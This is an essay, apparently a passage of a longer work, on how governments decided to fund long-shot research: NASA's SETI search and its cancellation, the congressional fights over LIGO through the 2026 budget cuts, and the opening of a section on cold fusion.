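| Life begins (*f*l) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Intelligence evolves (*f*i) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Species builds transmitters (*f*c) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Years of transmission (*L*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilisations transmitting now (*N*) | 100,000 | 0.001 |

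The scientists who first discussed the Drake equation, at a 1961 meeting in Green Bank, West Virginia, concluded that the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy might be below a thousand or as high as a billion.

The chance that a search of 1,000 stars, the number NASA later planned to target, will succeed depends heavily on how many civilisations there are. Suppose the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, with civilisations spread evenly among them. If there are a billion civilisations, about ten of the 1,000 stars should have one, but if there are only a thousand, the chance that any of them has one is about 1 in 100,000. Both figures also assume that every civilisation sends a signal strong enough for the telescope to pick up.

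Cocconi and Morrison wrote in 1959 that the chance of finding an extraterrestrial signal was hard to estimate, but would be zero without a search. That is nearly true, although an astronomer studying something else might find one by accident. But the same could be said of a search for Atlantis, and the argument leaves open whether success is likely enough, or valuable enough, to be worth the money.

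A funder who can't estimate the odds of success can still calculate what odds would justify the cost. In 1981 Proxmire put the cost of a full search at $50.9 million. At that cost, the break-even chance of detecting another civilisation would be about 0.1% if a detection were worth $50 billion, or about 5% if it were worth $1 billion. The calculation depends on the value of a detection, which people dispute at least as much as the odds.

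### The Golden Fleece

NASA first funded SETI in 1974, with $140,000, but the subject already had a reputation for being expensive. In 1971, engineers in a NASA summer study called Project Cyclops had designed an array of up to 1,000 giant antennas that would cost $6 billion to $10 billion. They meant for NASA to build the array in stages and search after each one, so NASA might have found a signal with a single antenna, for a few million dollars. But their report included a striking picture of the full array. According to Billingham, who had asked for the picture, many people saw it and the price and concluded that detecting extraterrestrials would cost billions.

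The 1978 request was far smaller. In *Confronting Political Realities* (1980), Marcia Smith breaks it down into $600,000 from NASA's space science office and $1.4 million from the office that tracked spacecraft. She puts the whole programme at $16 million over seven years. Smith was an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, and had consulted for NASA's SETI workshops.

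Proxmire gave the request his Golden Fleece, a monthly award for public spending he considered wasteful. A few months later, Congress removed the money. Billingham thought the award had hurt SETI's funding, but Smith denies that it was the deciding factor. NASA had won a Golden Fleece in 1976 for an extension to its Moon rock laboratory, and Congress paid for the extension anyway. Proxmire had also opposed the space shuttle since its earliest days but had not stopped it.

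Smith instead blames NASA's decision to give SETI its own line in the budget. NASA could have hidden the work in a general research fund, but Noel Hinners, who ran its space science program, thought the project had merit and should face public scrutiny. The project turned out to have little support. Many radio astronomers feared that it would take money from projects they cared about more. NASA had no supporting study from the National Academy of Sciences, because Hinners had thought the request too small to need one. The public seemed to enjoy talks about aliens, but few people wrote to Congress.

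One of Smith's own details doesn't fit this explanation well. The House Appropriations Committee cut only the $1.4 million because its staff could not find the other $600,000 in NASA's three-volume budget, even though the $600,000 was the part with its own line. Smith may also underrate Proxmire, who had more influence than most senators because he chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's money. But she is probably right that the award could not have stopped a programme with strong support. The two committees that authorise NASA's programmes had approved SETI, and either the full House or the full Senate could have voted to restore its funding, as the House had done for a Jupiter probe the year before.

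SETI's newness also made it easy to cut. *Let's Get SETI Through Congress*, an editorial by supporters in *Cosmic Search*, complained that legislators looking for savings nip off new buds when they should be sawing off dead branches. The complaint has some merit, since an old programme has staff and contractors who will protest. But a new programme also costs the least to stop, because nobody has yet built anything for it.

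### Proxmire's four arguments

NASA continued the work on a smaller scale, spending $500,000 in 1980 and $1 million in 1981. Proxmire felt that the agency was evading a decision by Congress, and Reason's *NASA Flimflams Congress* shows that others did too. On 30 July 1981 he proposed barring NASA from spending another $1 million on SETI in 1982. His speech, which Cosmic Search reprinted, gave four reasons.

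He first objected to the cost, saying that a full search, at $50.9 million over ten years, was a luxury when Congress was struggling to cut spending. That is about $5 million a year, or 0.1% of NASA's budget at the time. The Senate, however, was deciding whether to spend about $1 million on developing equipment, and could look at the results before paying for anything more. This is a better answer to his objection than the small percentage, which is a poor defence because every small programme could use it.

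Staged funding suits SETI less well than it suits most research. A prototype can show whether a receiver works and what a full search would cost, but not whether anyone is transmitting. The search also has no obvious stopping point. If civilisations are rare, finding no signal from 1,000 stars barely changes the chance of finding one from the next 1,000. SETI supporters who want staged funding therefore need to say beforehand how much searching without a signal would persuade them to stop.

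Proxmire also thought there was an excellent chance that there was nobody to find. He relied on Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, who argued that any civilisation able to send radio messages between the stars would also learn to travel between them. If it built probes that could copy themselves, they would spread through the galaxy within a few million years. Nobody has found such a probe in the solar system, so Tipler concluded that humans are alone in the galaxy.

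Drake and Bernard Oliver, the engineer who had led the Cyclops study, replied that interstellar travel is far more expensive than radio, so a civilisation might well send signals instead of travelling. The editors of Cosmic Search objected that Tipler had merely assumed that anyone would build the probes, and suggested that a civilisation with a politician like Senator Proxmire would never have launched them.

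Those replies work better if civilisations are few. It is not very surprising if ten civilisations have all failed or declined to fill the galaxy with probes, but if there are a million, a single exception would prove the replies wrong. Tipler's argument therefore counts most against the high estimates of *N*, which also give a search its best chance. It should lower anyone's estimate of the odds that a search will succeed, though not to zero.

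Proxmire added that there was no evidence of intelligent life elsewhere. This was true but not very informative, because people had searched so little. NASA expected its new system to be ten million times more capable than all previous searches combined.

He next objected that a message would be useless because it might be more than a million years old and its senders might be extinct before anyone could reply. But the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light-years across, so a message that old would have to come from another galaxy, and NASA was mainly interested in much closer stars. The programme also did not depend on a two-way exchange. NASA's advisers were not planning one, which is why they had replaced "communication" with "search" in the programme's name in 1975.

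Proxmire made the point better in a letter that November. He doubted that a signal would contain valuable technical information, or that anyone could decipher it if it did. If so, a detection would reveal that another civilisation had existed, and perhaps little else. NASA's scientific working group thought that this alone would be among humanity's most important achievements. Astronomical evidence can't settle how much that knowledge would be worth. People who agree with the working group should be willing to fund a search at quite low odds, unlike those who would find the news merely interesting.

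Finally, Proxmire said that paying for the search would send the wrong signal to taxpayers. This argument is about appearances, but it has some merit because legislators spend other people's money. Smith had observed that a voter willing to give SETI a dollar might change his mind if the money could instead help someone on a fixed income keep the heating on. But almost any space science would lose that comparison, and Proxmire did not propose spending the $1 million on heating.

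In a letter to Proxmire from an observatory in Florida, Barry Perlman said that a congressman had once attacked Samuel Morse's telegraph line in almost identical terms. The comparison is entertaining but weak evidence, because politicians have also attacked plenty of projects that deserved it, and people tend to forget those speeches.

None of these answers came up in the Senate. The senators managing the bill for the two parties accepted the amendment at once, and SETI lost its funding for 1982.

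### From reprieve to cancellation

The ban lasted a year. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, met senior officials and scientists, who decided to put SETI back in the budget request for 1983. The astronomer Carl Sagan and others then convinced Proxmire that the search was legitimate science, and according to NASA's history he did not oppose it again. Sagan also published a petition from 70 scientists, seven of them Nobel laureates, who said that no theoretical argument could replace an actual search. The National Academy of Sciences' ten-year survey of astronomy recommended SETI as one of seven medium-sized new programmes. NASA gave it $1.65 million for 1983.

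The main change was that eminent scientists now backed the search in public, as Smith had said they would need to. Nobody had learned anything in the meantime that made a signal seem more likely.

Between 1985 and 1987, NASA engineers tested a prototype receiver with 74,000 channels, which picked up the signal from the Pioneer 10 spacecraft's one-watt transmitter from 4.5 billion miles away. This showed that the equipment could detect a faint artificial signal, although the engineers knew where to point it. In 1987 NASA adopted a plan for a ten-year search costing $73.5 million.

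By 1992 the programme's cost was $100 million, and it had been renamed the High Resolution Microwave Survey. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Peers Into Space To Search for Signs Of Other Civilizations*, NASA would survey the entire sky and also target about a thousand stars. The sky survey would cover every direction but would be about a thousand times less sensitive than the targeted search. Observations began on 12 October 1992.

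On 22 September 1993 Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed ending the programme, which was due to receive $12.3 million from an $87 billion spending bill. Barbara Mikulski, Phil Gramm and Jay Rockefeller defended it, but Bryan won easily.

Accounts of the vote on Bryan's amendment differ. *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, gives a count of 23 to 77, while other accounts mention only a voice vote. These could both be right, because the U.S. Senate's official list of votes shows that the recorded vote was on a motion to table the amendment, which would have killed it. That motion failed. The list has no recorded vote on the amendment itself, so the Senate probably adopted it by voice immediately afterwards.

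House and Senate negotiators then agreed to leave SETI $1 million, which AIP's *Conference Report Language on NASA* (1993) says NASA could use only to close the programme. NASA's planned multi-year search had run for less than a year.

### Why SETI and not the space station?

Bryan's public case relied heavily on jokes. The Independent reported that he called the programme a "great Martian chase" and complained that it had yet to bag one little green fellow. If he meant this as evidence, it was weak, because even a supporter would not have expected a result in the first year.

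Other members of Congress had made similar jokes. In 1990 Representative Silvio Conte told the House that it need not spend $6 million looking for aliens when a supermarket tabloid cost 75 cents. In 1992 Representative John Duncan got the House to remove SETI from an authorisation bill. Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff called the problem the "giggle factor", because mocking the programme was an easy way to get into the newspapers.

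Conte also made the serious point that many people could not find affordable housing. This opportunity-cost argument would apply even if aliens were certain to exist. It would have been stronger if he had shown that the $6 million would go to housing.

The federal deficit mattered too. The day before Bryan's amendment, Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, taunted colleagues who had recently demanded more spending cuts and challenged them to start with the space station (Congressional Record, 1993). The Senate rejected that cut by 59 votes to 40, and its bill gave the station $1.946 billion, about 158 times as much as SETI would have received.

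So the deficit can explain why senators were looking for something to cut, but not why they chose SETI. Critics questioned the station's scientific value as well as its cost, but its contracts supported jobs, and John Kerry of Massachusetts told the Senate that five states held 85% of those contracts. Few people in any state depended on SETI. The historian Stephen Garber reached a similar conclusion in a 1999 study of the cancellation. According to The Space Review's summary of his work, the programme was so small that it had few advocates in the space industry. Its supporters had often pointed out how little it cost, but its small budget also meant that closing it would hurt hardly anyone.

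Garber also found that Bryan had long opposed SETI and showed little interest in talking to NASA about it. Publicity about the launch may have helped provoke him. According to KQED, he told NASA's new head, Daniel Goldin, that something in the budget failed the "smell test", and Goldin knew few details about the programme and was unprepared for the hostility. Bryan also tried to cut spending outside science. The day after the SETI vote, the Senate refused to table his amendment to end price support for wool and mohair.

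A lack of scientific support explains the 1993 decision less well than the 1978 one. By 1993 the search had the Academy's recommendation, working equipment and ten years of steady funding. Smith had thought such backing would help SETI get money, and it did, but it did not protect the programme from a determined senator in a year when his colleagues wanted to be seen cutting spending.

### Private money and NASA's long absence

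The SETI Institute, a Californian non-profit that had worked for NASA, took over the search of individual stars and renamed it Project Phoenix. Oliver, a Hewlett-Packard executive before he joined NASA, helped rescue the search. The Christian Science Monitor reported early on that donors had given $4.4 million of the $7.3 million the institute needed to keep going until the middle of the following year. The SETI League, a smaller group of enthusiasts, took up another part of the work. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for a new search, Breakthrough Listen.

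Bryan could have argued for the cut on the grounds that government money adds less when donors will pay for a programme. But that argument is risky to rely on, since he had no way of knowing that donors would come forward. SETI was also unusually well placed to find them, because the public fascination with aliens that made it easy to mock in Congress also helped it raise money easily. A search for an obscure particle or an unglamorous vaccine might have found no donors.

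Project Phoenix had observed about 800 nearby stars by 2004 without finding a signal, and no other search has produced a confirmed one. NASA's targeted search would therefore probably have found nothing either. This somewhat supports the decision to cancel it, though a cautious supporter would also have predicted that result. NASA's planned survey of the full sky is harder to judge, because donors did not fund a replacement on the same scale.

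Drake told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that delay was also a problem because human radio interference was making the search harder and more expensive every year. Losing the people was more serious. Billingham's team had taken two decades to assemble, and NASA cancelled its work just after finishing the equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Cosmos* notes.

NASA then stayed away from SETI for about 25 years, though no law required it to. *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argued that the field had withered and had almost no way to train newcomers because NASA had no SETI programme and did not invite astronomers to propose projects.

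Congressional interest revived in 2018, when a House bill proposed $10 million over two years for NASA to look for technosignatures, meaning detectable signs of technology on other worlds. In Live Science's *Congress Wants to Spend $10 Million to Search for Aliens*, Jill Tarter, who had been chief scientist of the cancelled search, said that passing the bill would mark a major change in attitudes. As an authorisation bill, it could permit the spending but not provide the money.

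NASA has since paid for a few small studies. In 2020 it gave a grant to a team led by Adam Frank of the University of Rochester to work out what signs of technology, or technosignatures, might look like in the light from distant planets. NASA says it is still very interested in technosignatures, but it has not restarted anything like the 1992 programme. Further grants will have to compete for money in a science budget that was uncertain in December 2026. According to AIP, Senate appropriators, unlike the House, wanted modest increases for NASA science, with a deadline of 11 December.

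### The comparison with dark matter

The astronomer Jason Wright has compared SETI with the search for dark matter particles. Dark matter is the unseen material whose gravity appears to hold galaxies together. Physicists have spent decades building increasingly sensitive detectors for the particles that might make it up. They have not confirmed any, but governments have continued to fund the search, and few politicians have called it a waste of money or joked about it.

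A good reply to Wright is that astronomers can measure dark matter's gravity, so they have strong evidence that something is there, whereas they have no such evidence of other civilisations. Physicists also learn more from a null result in a dark matter detector, because it rules out particular theories about the particle's mass and behaviour. Detecting no signal from a star rules out only a transmitter above a certain strength, on the frequencies the telescope covered, during the observation.

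But even if dark matter exists, it might not consist of particles that these detectors can catch, in which case the experiments would fail however long they ran. Funders accept this risk because the answer would be important and physicists broadly agree on what to try next. SETI's supporters could also argue that their question is important, though they agree less on where to look. The difference in the odds may justify spending more on dark matter, but not treating one search as physics and the other as a joke. Equal treatment would not necessarily help SETI, since a consistent sceptic could also cut the dark matter experiments. In the early 1990s, though, Congress was inconsistent about long shots. It ended funding for SETI while paying for LIGO, a far more expensive gravitational-wave detector that might have found nothing.

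## Gravitational-wave detection, 1990 to today

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has one detector in Washington State and another in Louisiana. They look for gravitational waves, which Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. These waves are ripples in space that travel at the speed of light, and violent events such as collisions between black holes produce the strongest ones. In 1990, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked Congress for money to build LIGO, nobody had detected a gravitational wave directly, and even the project's supporters thought its first detectors would probably not detect any.

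### What LIGO measures

Each detector has two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A laser beam splits in two, and each half travels along one arm inside a vacuum pipe, bounces between mirrors and comes back. A passing wave stretches one arm while it squeezes the other, so the two halves of the beam return slightly out of step.

A typical wave changes the length of a four-kilometre arm by about one part in 10²¹, or a few thousandths of the width of a proton. Earth tremors and passing traffic can shake the mirrors by more than this, so engineers have to isolate them very well. Even then, a single detector can't reliably tell a wave from a local disturbance. *Lasers, Mirrors, and Gravitational Waves* (1991), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, explained that a real wave would trigger both detectors within a sixtieth of a second of each other.

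Small gains in sensitivity greatly increase the number of collisions a detector can pick up. Gravitational waves weaken in proportion to the distance they travel, so a detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up the same collision from twice as far away. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume and should contain about eight times as many collisions. If an average of one collision occurs within a detector's range every 50 years, the detector has about an 18% chance of picking one up in ten years. A detector ten times as sensitive would cover a thousand times the volume, with about 20 collisions in range each year.

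LIGO's first detectors could pick up a collision between two neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars, up to about 50 million light-years away. Astronomers thought such collisions were probably too rare for one to happen that close within a few years, so LIGO's designers planned buildings and vacuum pipes that could house a series of better detectors over twenty years or more.

### The case against building it

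In March 1991, Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the House science committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure gravitational waves. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, which put LIGO's price at $211 million, he also thought the money would be better spent on small-science projects.

Tyson was right about the first detectors, which observed for years and found nothing. He was wrong about the observatory as a whole, which detected gravitational waves after a later upgrade. But Congress was not voting on that upgrade in 1991, and nobody could promise that a future Congress would pay for it.

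Opponents could also have argued that if the first detectors would probably find nothing, NSF should have paid for small prototypes until lasers and mirrors improved, and then built a single observatory that was likely to work. The best reply is that a prototype can't reveal every problem of a full-sized detector. Caltech's prototype had 40-metre arms, a hundredth of the length LIGO needed, and the team had never run anything on LIGO's scale. The case for waiting was still reasonable, because it is hard to know how many years the first detectors saved.

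LIGO would be the largest project NSF had ever funded, and many scientists, especially astronomers, shared Tyson's concern about the money. Walter Massey, who became NSF's director in 1991, later told UChicago News that they wanted to spend it on telescopes or other proven, less risky projects. Proxmire had not proposed a better use for SETI's money, but the astronomers had one in mind for LIGO's, and a good telescope was almost certain to discover something.

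Their argument depended on telescopes getting the money. When a House panel voted to remove LIGO's $23 million from NSF's 1992 budget, there was no guarantee that other research would receive it. Massey was furious and blamed scientists for helping Congress make the cut. He asked members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, to tell their colleagues that such behaviour was "not helpful". His advice was politically sensible, but it didn't address Tyson's point about sensitivity.

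Congress had already refused to fund LIGO once. According to AIP's *LIGO* (1999), a retrospective based on the institute's policy bulletins, a House subcommittee member asked Massey's predecessor, Erich Bloch, in 1990, "What's the great loss?" if LIGO was not built. The House and Senate subcommittees both rejected NSF's request, and the agency received $500,000 for more research and development.

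In 1991 the House again offered LIGO only $500,000, and a House science subcommittee passed a bill that prohibited spending on construction. Representative Atkins complained that physicists often assumed the need for their projects was self-evident. His complaint was reasonable, because legislators can't compare LIGO with other uses of the money unless somebody explains what a detection would be worth. Senate appropriators then approved the full request of $23.5 million, and in September negotiators from the two chambers agreed to that amount.

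### The case for building it

Massey later described the proposal as building "a machine that you don't know will work" to find something that might not exist.

The second doubt was weaker than he made it sound. In 1974 the astronomers Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars orbiting each other. Later measurements showed the orbit shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicts for stars losing energy as gravitational waves. So by 1991 physicists had strong indirect evidence that the waves existed. They were much less sure how often collisions happened and whether anyone could build a sensitive enough detector.

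NSF had been funding early studies since 1975. When the project reached the National Science Board in 1984, an advisory committee warned of large risks and uncertainties but judged the science "so important as to be worth a substantial investment". The board recalled this advice in a statement that SpaceNews published after the detection. Detecting the waves could do much more than confirm Einstein's prediction. *LIGO* (1992), the project team's article in Science, proposed using them to study black holes, the matter inside neutron stars and the very early universe.

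The board also stressed that NSF was the only American supporter of ground-based gravitational-wave research. No company was likely to pay for it, since knowledge about black holes is hard to sell. A refusal by NSF would therefore probably end the work in the United States, but the board still needed to show that LIGO was worth more than NSF's other projects.

### Paying in steps

LIGO is a good example of staged funding, although its steps were large. The table gives approximate figures for the main ones.

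| Stage | Cost | Distance at which it could detect colliding neutron stars |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and design, from 1975 | Small grants | Too short for a likely detection |
| First detectors, observing from 2002 to 2010 | $297 million to build | 50 million light-years |
| Upgraded detectors, approved in 2008, first run in 2015 | $200 million for the upgrade | 250 million light-years |
| Further improvements, observing from 2023 to 2025 | $48 million a year to run LIGO (2024) | 520 to 620 million light-years |

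The first detectors reached the sensitivity their designers had aimed for, but they were late. The team started searching in 2002, although in 1992 it had expected to start in 1998.

The years without a detection were only a weak reason to stop in 2008, because the first detectors would probably have found nothing even if collisions were as common as astronomers thought. Suppose a funder was 90% confident that collisions were that common, and that the detectors had a 10% chance of catching one if they were and no chance otherwise. After the detectors found nothing, the funder's confidence should have fallen only to 89%.

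A failure by the upgraded detectors would have been much stronger evidence. If they had a 95% chance of detecting a collision under the astronomers' estimates and still found nothing, the same funder's confidence should have fallen to about 29%. LIGO's supporters could say roughly how sensitive a detector had to be before finding nothing would count seriously against the project. This gave LIGO a natural point at which to reconsider, which SETI lacks.

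The first detectors had shown that the team could build and run them at full size, which made the upgrade more likely to work. The buildings and vacuum pipes were already in place, so the upgrade cost much less than a new observatory.

LIGO's two upgraded detectors recorded the same signal on 14 September 2015, almost as soon as they were running. It came from two black holes that had collided 1.3 billion years ago. Black holes of that size produce much stronger waves than neutron stars, so LIGO could detect them from much farther away. Three of the project's leaders, Rainer Weiss, Barry Barish and Kip Thorne, won the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics.

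Henry (2016), in *Bipartisan Excitement Distinguishes Hearing on Discovery of Gravitational Waves*, put the total cost by then at $1.1 billion. That is about five times the price Congress debated in 1991, although the later figure also covers the upgrade and many years of operation. NSF could have stopped after building the first detectors, which were likely to fail, but it would already have spent more than a quarter of the total on them.

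The break-even calculation also depends on whether it covers only the first detectors or the whole programme. In 1994 NSF planned to spend $365 million building the first detectors and running them until 2001. If they had a 5% chance of success, a detection would have had to be worth $7.3 billion to justify that cost by itself. If the whole $1.1 billion programme had a 60% chance, the required value would have been about $1.8 billion. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows why supporters wanted Congress to consider the later detectors as well as the first.

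Supporters of almost any failing programme can argue that the next machine will work. LIGO's supporters had better grounds than most, because they could calculate how many more collisions a given improvement would bring within range and had a plausible design for making that improvement.

### What protected the project

The Inside Science opinion piece *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016) argues that LIGO prevailed because of political momentum rather than its scientific merits. In February 1992, Massey announced the two sites alongside members of Congress from Washington and Louisiana, and they spent much of the briefing on the economic benefits to the two communities. The following year, a House subcommittee chairman asked Massey whether projects like LIGO became impossible to cut once they had started, and he agreed that they did, to general laughter.

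Support from the two eventual host states can't fully explain why the Senate rescued LIGO in the summer of 1991, months before Massey announced the sites. Some senators may have hoped that their own states would be chosen. The host states' support probably mattered more afterwards, when Congress was looking for savings and LIGO again received less than NSF had requested.

Having a host state was not enough to save a project. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator already under construction in Texas, and agreed to end NASA's search for alien signals (SETI). LIGO was much cheaper than the accelerator, and its agency was better prepared to defend it than NASA had been to defend SETI.

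In July 1994 Senate appropriators complained of continuing management problems at one of LIGO's sites and barred NSF from spending the project's 1995 money until the National Science Board had approved a new management plan. Barish took over as director and reorganised the project, giving people clearer responsibilities and strengthening the checks on their work.

The board approved the plan that November and raised the budget to $365.4 million. AIP's *Good News for NSF’s Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994) breaks down the total:

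| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Construction and related research already approved | 212.0 |
| Stretching construction from four years to seven | 36.6 |
| Extra staff | 16.0 |
| Extra contingency money | 9.0 |
| Other increases, mostly for more sophisticated detectors | 23.1 |
| Commissioning and operation, 1997 to 2001 | 68.7 |

Congress may have caused part of the rise in LIGO's cost by giving the project less than it needed. A critic in 1994 could have cited that rise as a reason to stop. A Congressional Research Service study of 30 large federal science projects, described by Inside Science, linked many of their cost overruns to earlier underfunding by Congress. Several similar projects lost their funding after such delays and overruns, so legislators who underfund a project out of caution can help cause it to fail.

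The appropriators' threat was probably good for LIGO. They withheld $85 million over two years until NSF had fixed a specific problem, and the new team then met its milestones. LIGO's managers had reason to believe that Congress would stop paying. Massey's joke about projects that nobody can cut describes what happens when managers no longer believe this.

Physicists at LIGO could also use Einstein's equations to predict what a collision should look like in the data, and observations of the pair of neutron stars had given them good reason to trust those equations. This made it easier to defend the project through years without a detection, and much easier to recognise the signal when it came.

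### What one success can prove

At a House hearing in February 2016, Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson cited LIGO as an example of what the country would lose if it stopped trusting its scientists. She recalled that many members of Congress had opposed funding the search 25 years earlier, but that enough had "dared to imagine".

People tell this story because LIGO worked. Suppose Congress funds 20 unrelated projects, each with a 5% chance of success. There is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and its supporters will then say that the doubters were wrong, even though the doubters may have estimated the odds correctly for all 20. A project's success is some evidence that its odds had been good if a historian picked the project at random, but most of that evidence is lost when the historian picks LIGO because it succeeded.

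In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. Any lessons about risky research drawn from LIGO should also take into account Weber's work and all the risky projects that have been forgotten.

LIGO has produced hundreds of detections since the first and opened a new way to study the universe, so its supporters have a strong case. But these results do not show that the astronomers were wrong about the best use of the money, because nobody knows what they would have found with $1.1 billion of extra telescopes.

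At the hearing, NSF's Fleming Crim also mentioned advances in vibration isolation, mirror coatings and vacuum technology. These are real benefits, but telescopes would have produced spin-offs too.

LIGO's supporters said in advance that the first detectors would probably find nothing and that much more sensitive ones would probably find something. Both forecasts were correct. Physicists had based them on a well-tested theory and a rough estimate of how often stars collide. LIGO is therefore better evidence for funding long shots with forecasts of this kind than for funding long shots in general. A funder could reasonably give such projects more weight than ones whose supporters can only point out that other long shots have succeeded.

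### The proposed cuts of 2025 and 2026

Even after LIGO had detected gravitational waves, NSF proposed cutting its annual funding from $48 million to $29 million and operating only one of its two sites. The proposal was part of NSF's 2026 budget request, released in May 2025.

NSF's stated reason for the facility cuts was to concentrate on its highest priorities, a list that included its Antarctic programme and the new Rubin telescope in Chile but not LIGO. NSF did not argue that LIGO was unlikely to succeed. In its *Major Facilities Overview*, the part of the request that covers large facilities, it called LIGO the most sensitive gravitational-wave detector ever built.

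The proposed cut to LIGO seems to have had little to do with its particular merits. LIGO's budget would have fallen by 39.6%. The cuts would also have been between 39% and 42% for the research ships, the national magnet laboratory, the atmospheric research centre, the American share of two particle detectors in Geneva, and an ecological network that NSF had named as one of its highest priorities. These nearly uniform cuts appear to have been made to fit a request that would have reduced NSF's total budget by 57%. Most of the savings would have reduced federal science spending rather than funded better research.

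Closing one site would also have eliminated far more than 40% of the science, so the second LIGO site is worth much more than its share of the running costs. Gizmodo's *Trump’s Cuts Threaten Nobel-Winning Observatory That Detected Colliding Black Holes* explains that researchers with only one detector would struggle to tell a collision from a nearby tremor. Italy's Virgo detector could sometimes provide the second reading, but in the latest run it covered less than a quarter of the volume of space that a LIGO detector did.

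Congress rejected the cut. The spending law that President Trump signed in January 2026 gave LIGO at least $49 million, slightly more than it had been receiving (Dalal 2026, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills for NSF, NASA, and DOE*, American Astronomical Society). NSF as a whole received $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4%. Legislators argued for funding American science in general. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, called the proposed cuts "draconian" and described research spending as an investment in competitiveness.

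NSF asked for $29 million again in April 2026, but this time proposed to run both sites at "reduced tempo". This is probably a better way to save the same amount, because researchers could still check one detector's data against the other's whenever both were running. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) cited tight budgets as the reason for setting priorities, and favoured technologies such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

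In 1991 NSF defended LIGO against a sceptical Congress, but by 2026 their roles had largely reversed. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that NSF's standing in the executive branch had collapsed while the appropriations committees kept defending it. CC Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026) reported that on 24 April President Trump dismissed the whole National Science Board, which had backed LIGO since 1984 and approved its rescue plan in 1994.

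Support from Congress may also do less to secure research funding than it once did. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) relays a New York Times report that NSF had withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the previous year, money Congress had intended for research. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that, for 2027, House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF and Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase. NSF's budget had the same 11 December deadline as NASA's.

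## Cold fusion and messenger RNA, 1989 to today

While Congress was arguing about LIGO, expert reviewers were discouraging spending on cold fusion and rejecting grant applications for messenger RNA. Researchers in both fields needed only a laboratory bench and a modest budget, and hoped for enormously valuable results. Messenger RNA research led to vaccines that have saved millions of lives, but cold fusion research has yet to produce an experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

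### The claim from Utah

In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann from Southampton in England and Stanley Pons from the University of Utah, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. Nuclei repel each other strongly, so forcing them together normally takes temperatures like those inside a star. Pons and Fleischmann put two electrodes, one of them palladium, in a jar of heavy water and connected them to a battery. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The current split the water, and the palladium absorbed deuterium. They measured more heat than they thought any chemical process could produce, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

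Other scientists began trying to repeat the experiment within hours. The US Department of Energy asked a panel to assess the claim. The panel's report, *Cold Fusion Research* (Energy Research Advisory Board, 1989), estimated that Americans had spent "several tens of millions of dollars" on cold fusion experiments by that November. Most groups found no extra heat. Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021) counts 13 negative results among 18 experiments.

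Most of the positive results came from open cells, which let deuterium and oxygen escape as gas. The gas carries energy away, so experimenters added an estimate of this loss to the heat they measured. But if some of the gas recombined inside the cell, it released its energy there, and they counted that energy twice. The extra heat they reported was much smaller than the correction, so a little recombination could explain it.

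The lack of fusion products was a bigger problem. One watt of heat from fusion should come with about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second, along with radiation that is easier to detect than the heat. Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times too few neutrons. There was also no obvious reason for palladium to help fusion. Greco explains that deuterium atoms sit more than twice as far apart in palladium as in an ordinary deuterium molecule. Even in those molecules, fusion is so rare that a mass of deuterium equal to the sun's would produce about one reaction a year.

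The panel advised against special funding or research centres for cold fusion, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through existing programmes. The Department of Energy (1990) agreed on both points. In a second review in 2004, none of the 18 reviewers recommended a federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider good individual proposals.

This was sensible advice for a claim with poor odds and an enormous payoff, because a few good experiments cost far less than a research centre. The panel also saw that the experiments might never settle the question, because even the strongest proponents said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons. They could therefore dismiss any negative result as a day when it hadn't worked, and a funder who accepted that excuse would never have a reason to stop.

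### Three later attempts

Google started paying for a new investigation in 2015 and spent about $10 million on it. Researchers at several North American universities and a national laboratory repeated experiments of the 1989 kind with better instruments. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported no evidence of the effect. They did not rule it out, because they could not create the conditions in the metal that proponents consider most favourable. The project also produced better heat-measuring instruments and new ways to study metals that hold a lot of hydrogen. In an editorial, Nature's editors doubted that these benefits alone would justify spending more.

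In February 2023 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, awarded $10 million to eight teams to study low-energy nuclear reactions. The agency wanted to "break the stalemate" over whether the field had any value as a source of energy (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, 2023). Texas Tech University received $1.15 million to analyse materials and to measure nuclear products for the other teams (ARPA-E, 2025). Another team planned to look for neutrons, gamma rays and tiny amounts of heat, which addressed one of the 1989 panel's complaints, that most people who reported heat had not checked the same cell for fusion products.

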